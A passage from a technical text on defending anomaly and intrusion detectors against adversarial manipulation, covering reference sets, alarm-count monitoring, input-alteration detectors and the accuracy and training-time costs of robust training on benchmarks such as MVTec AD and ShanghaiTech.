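A trusted reference set of checked normal inputs and, if possible, known anomalies lets the team test whether the detector has changed. After each update, the team scores the set again and counts how many of the anomalies still exceed the threshold. The team also has to keep the set up to date and protect it from tampering. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that corrupted examples in a store of trusted training data can affect every later update. A reference set used only for testing avoids this risk to the model, but a corrupted one could still hide damage to the detector.

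Monitoring the alarm count reveals a flood quickly. The attack through 35 servers would add about 420 alarms an hour to the roughly 21 false alarms expected at a nominal rate of 0.05%. The team can then treat the flood as one incident and reserve some analysts for alarms from other sources. However, the team can't use the count to tell real alarms from false ones. The count may also look normal while an attacker shifts an adaptive threshold, especially one that aims for a constant alarm rate, so the team should track the threshold's value too.

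Extra detectors can check inputs for signs of alteration. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) proposes two that look for inconsistencies left by attempts to disguise malicious traffic. Each adds false alarms. The paper assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detectors, so they may work less well against one who does.

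Robust training changes the model instead of the threshold, and its main drawback is weaker detection on clean inputs. For COBRA on MVTec AD, robust training lowered the clean AUROC from 0.952 to 0.891. If normal and anomalous scores were Gaussian with equal spread, the share of clean anomalies caught at a 1% false positive rate would fall from 51% to 28%. Training also took 95 hours instead of 9.

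Training against larger perturbations doesn't always increase robustness. Nafez and colleagues trained versions of FrameShield on fully labelled ShanghaiTech videos and tested them all against perturbations of 0.5/255. Training against perturbations of that size gave an AUROC of 0.954 on clean videos and 0.901 under attack. Doubling the size of the training perturbations lowered these scores to 0.681 and 0.261.
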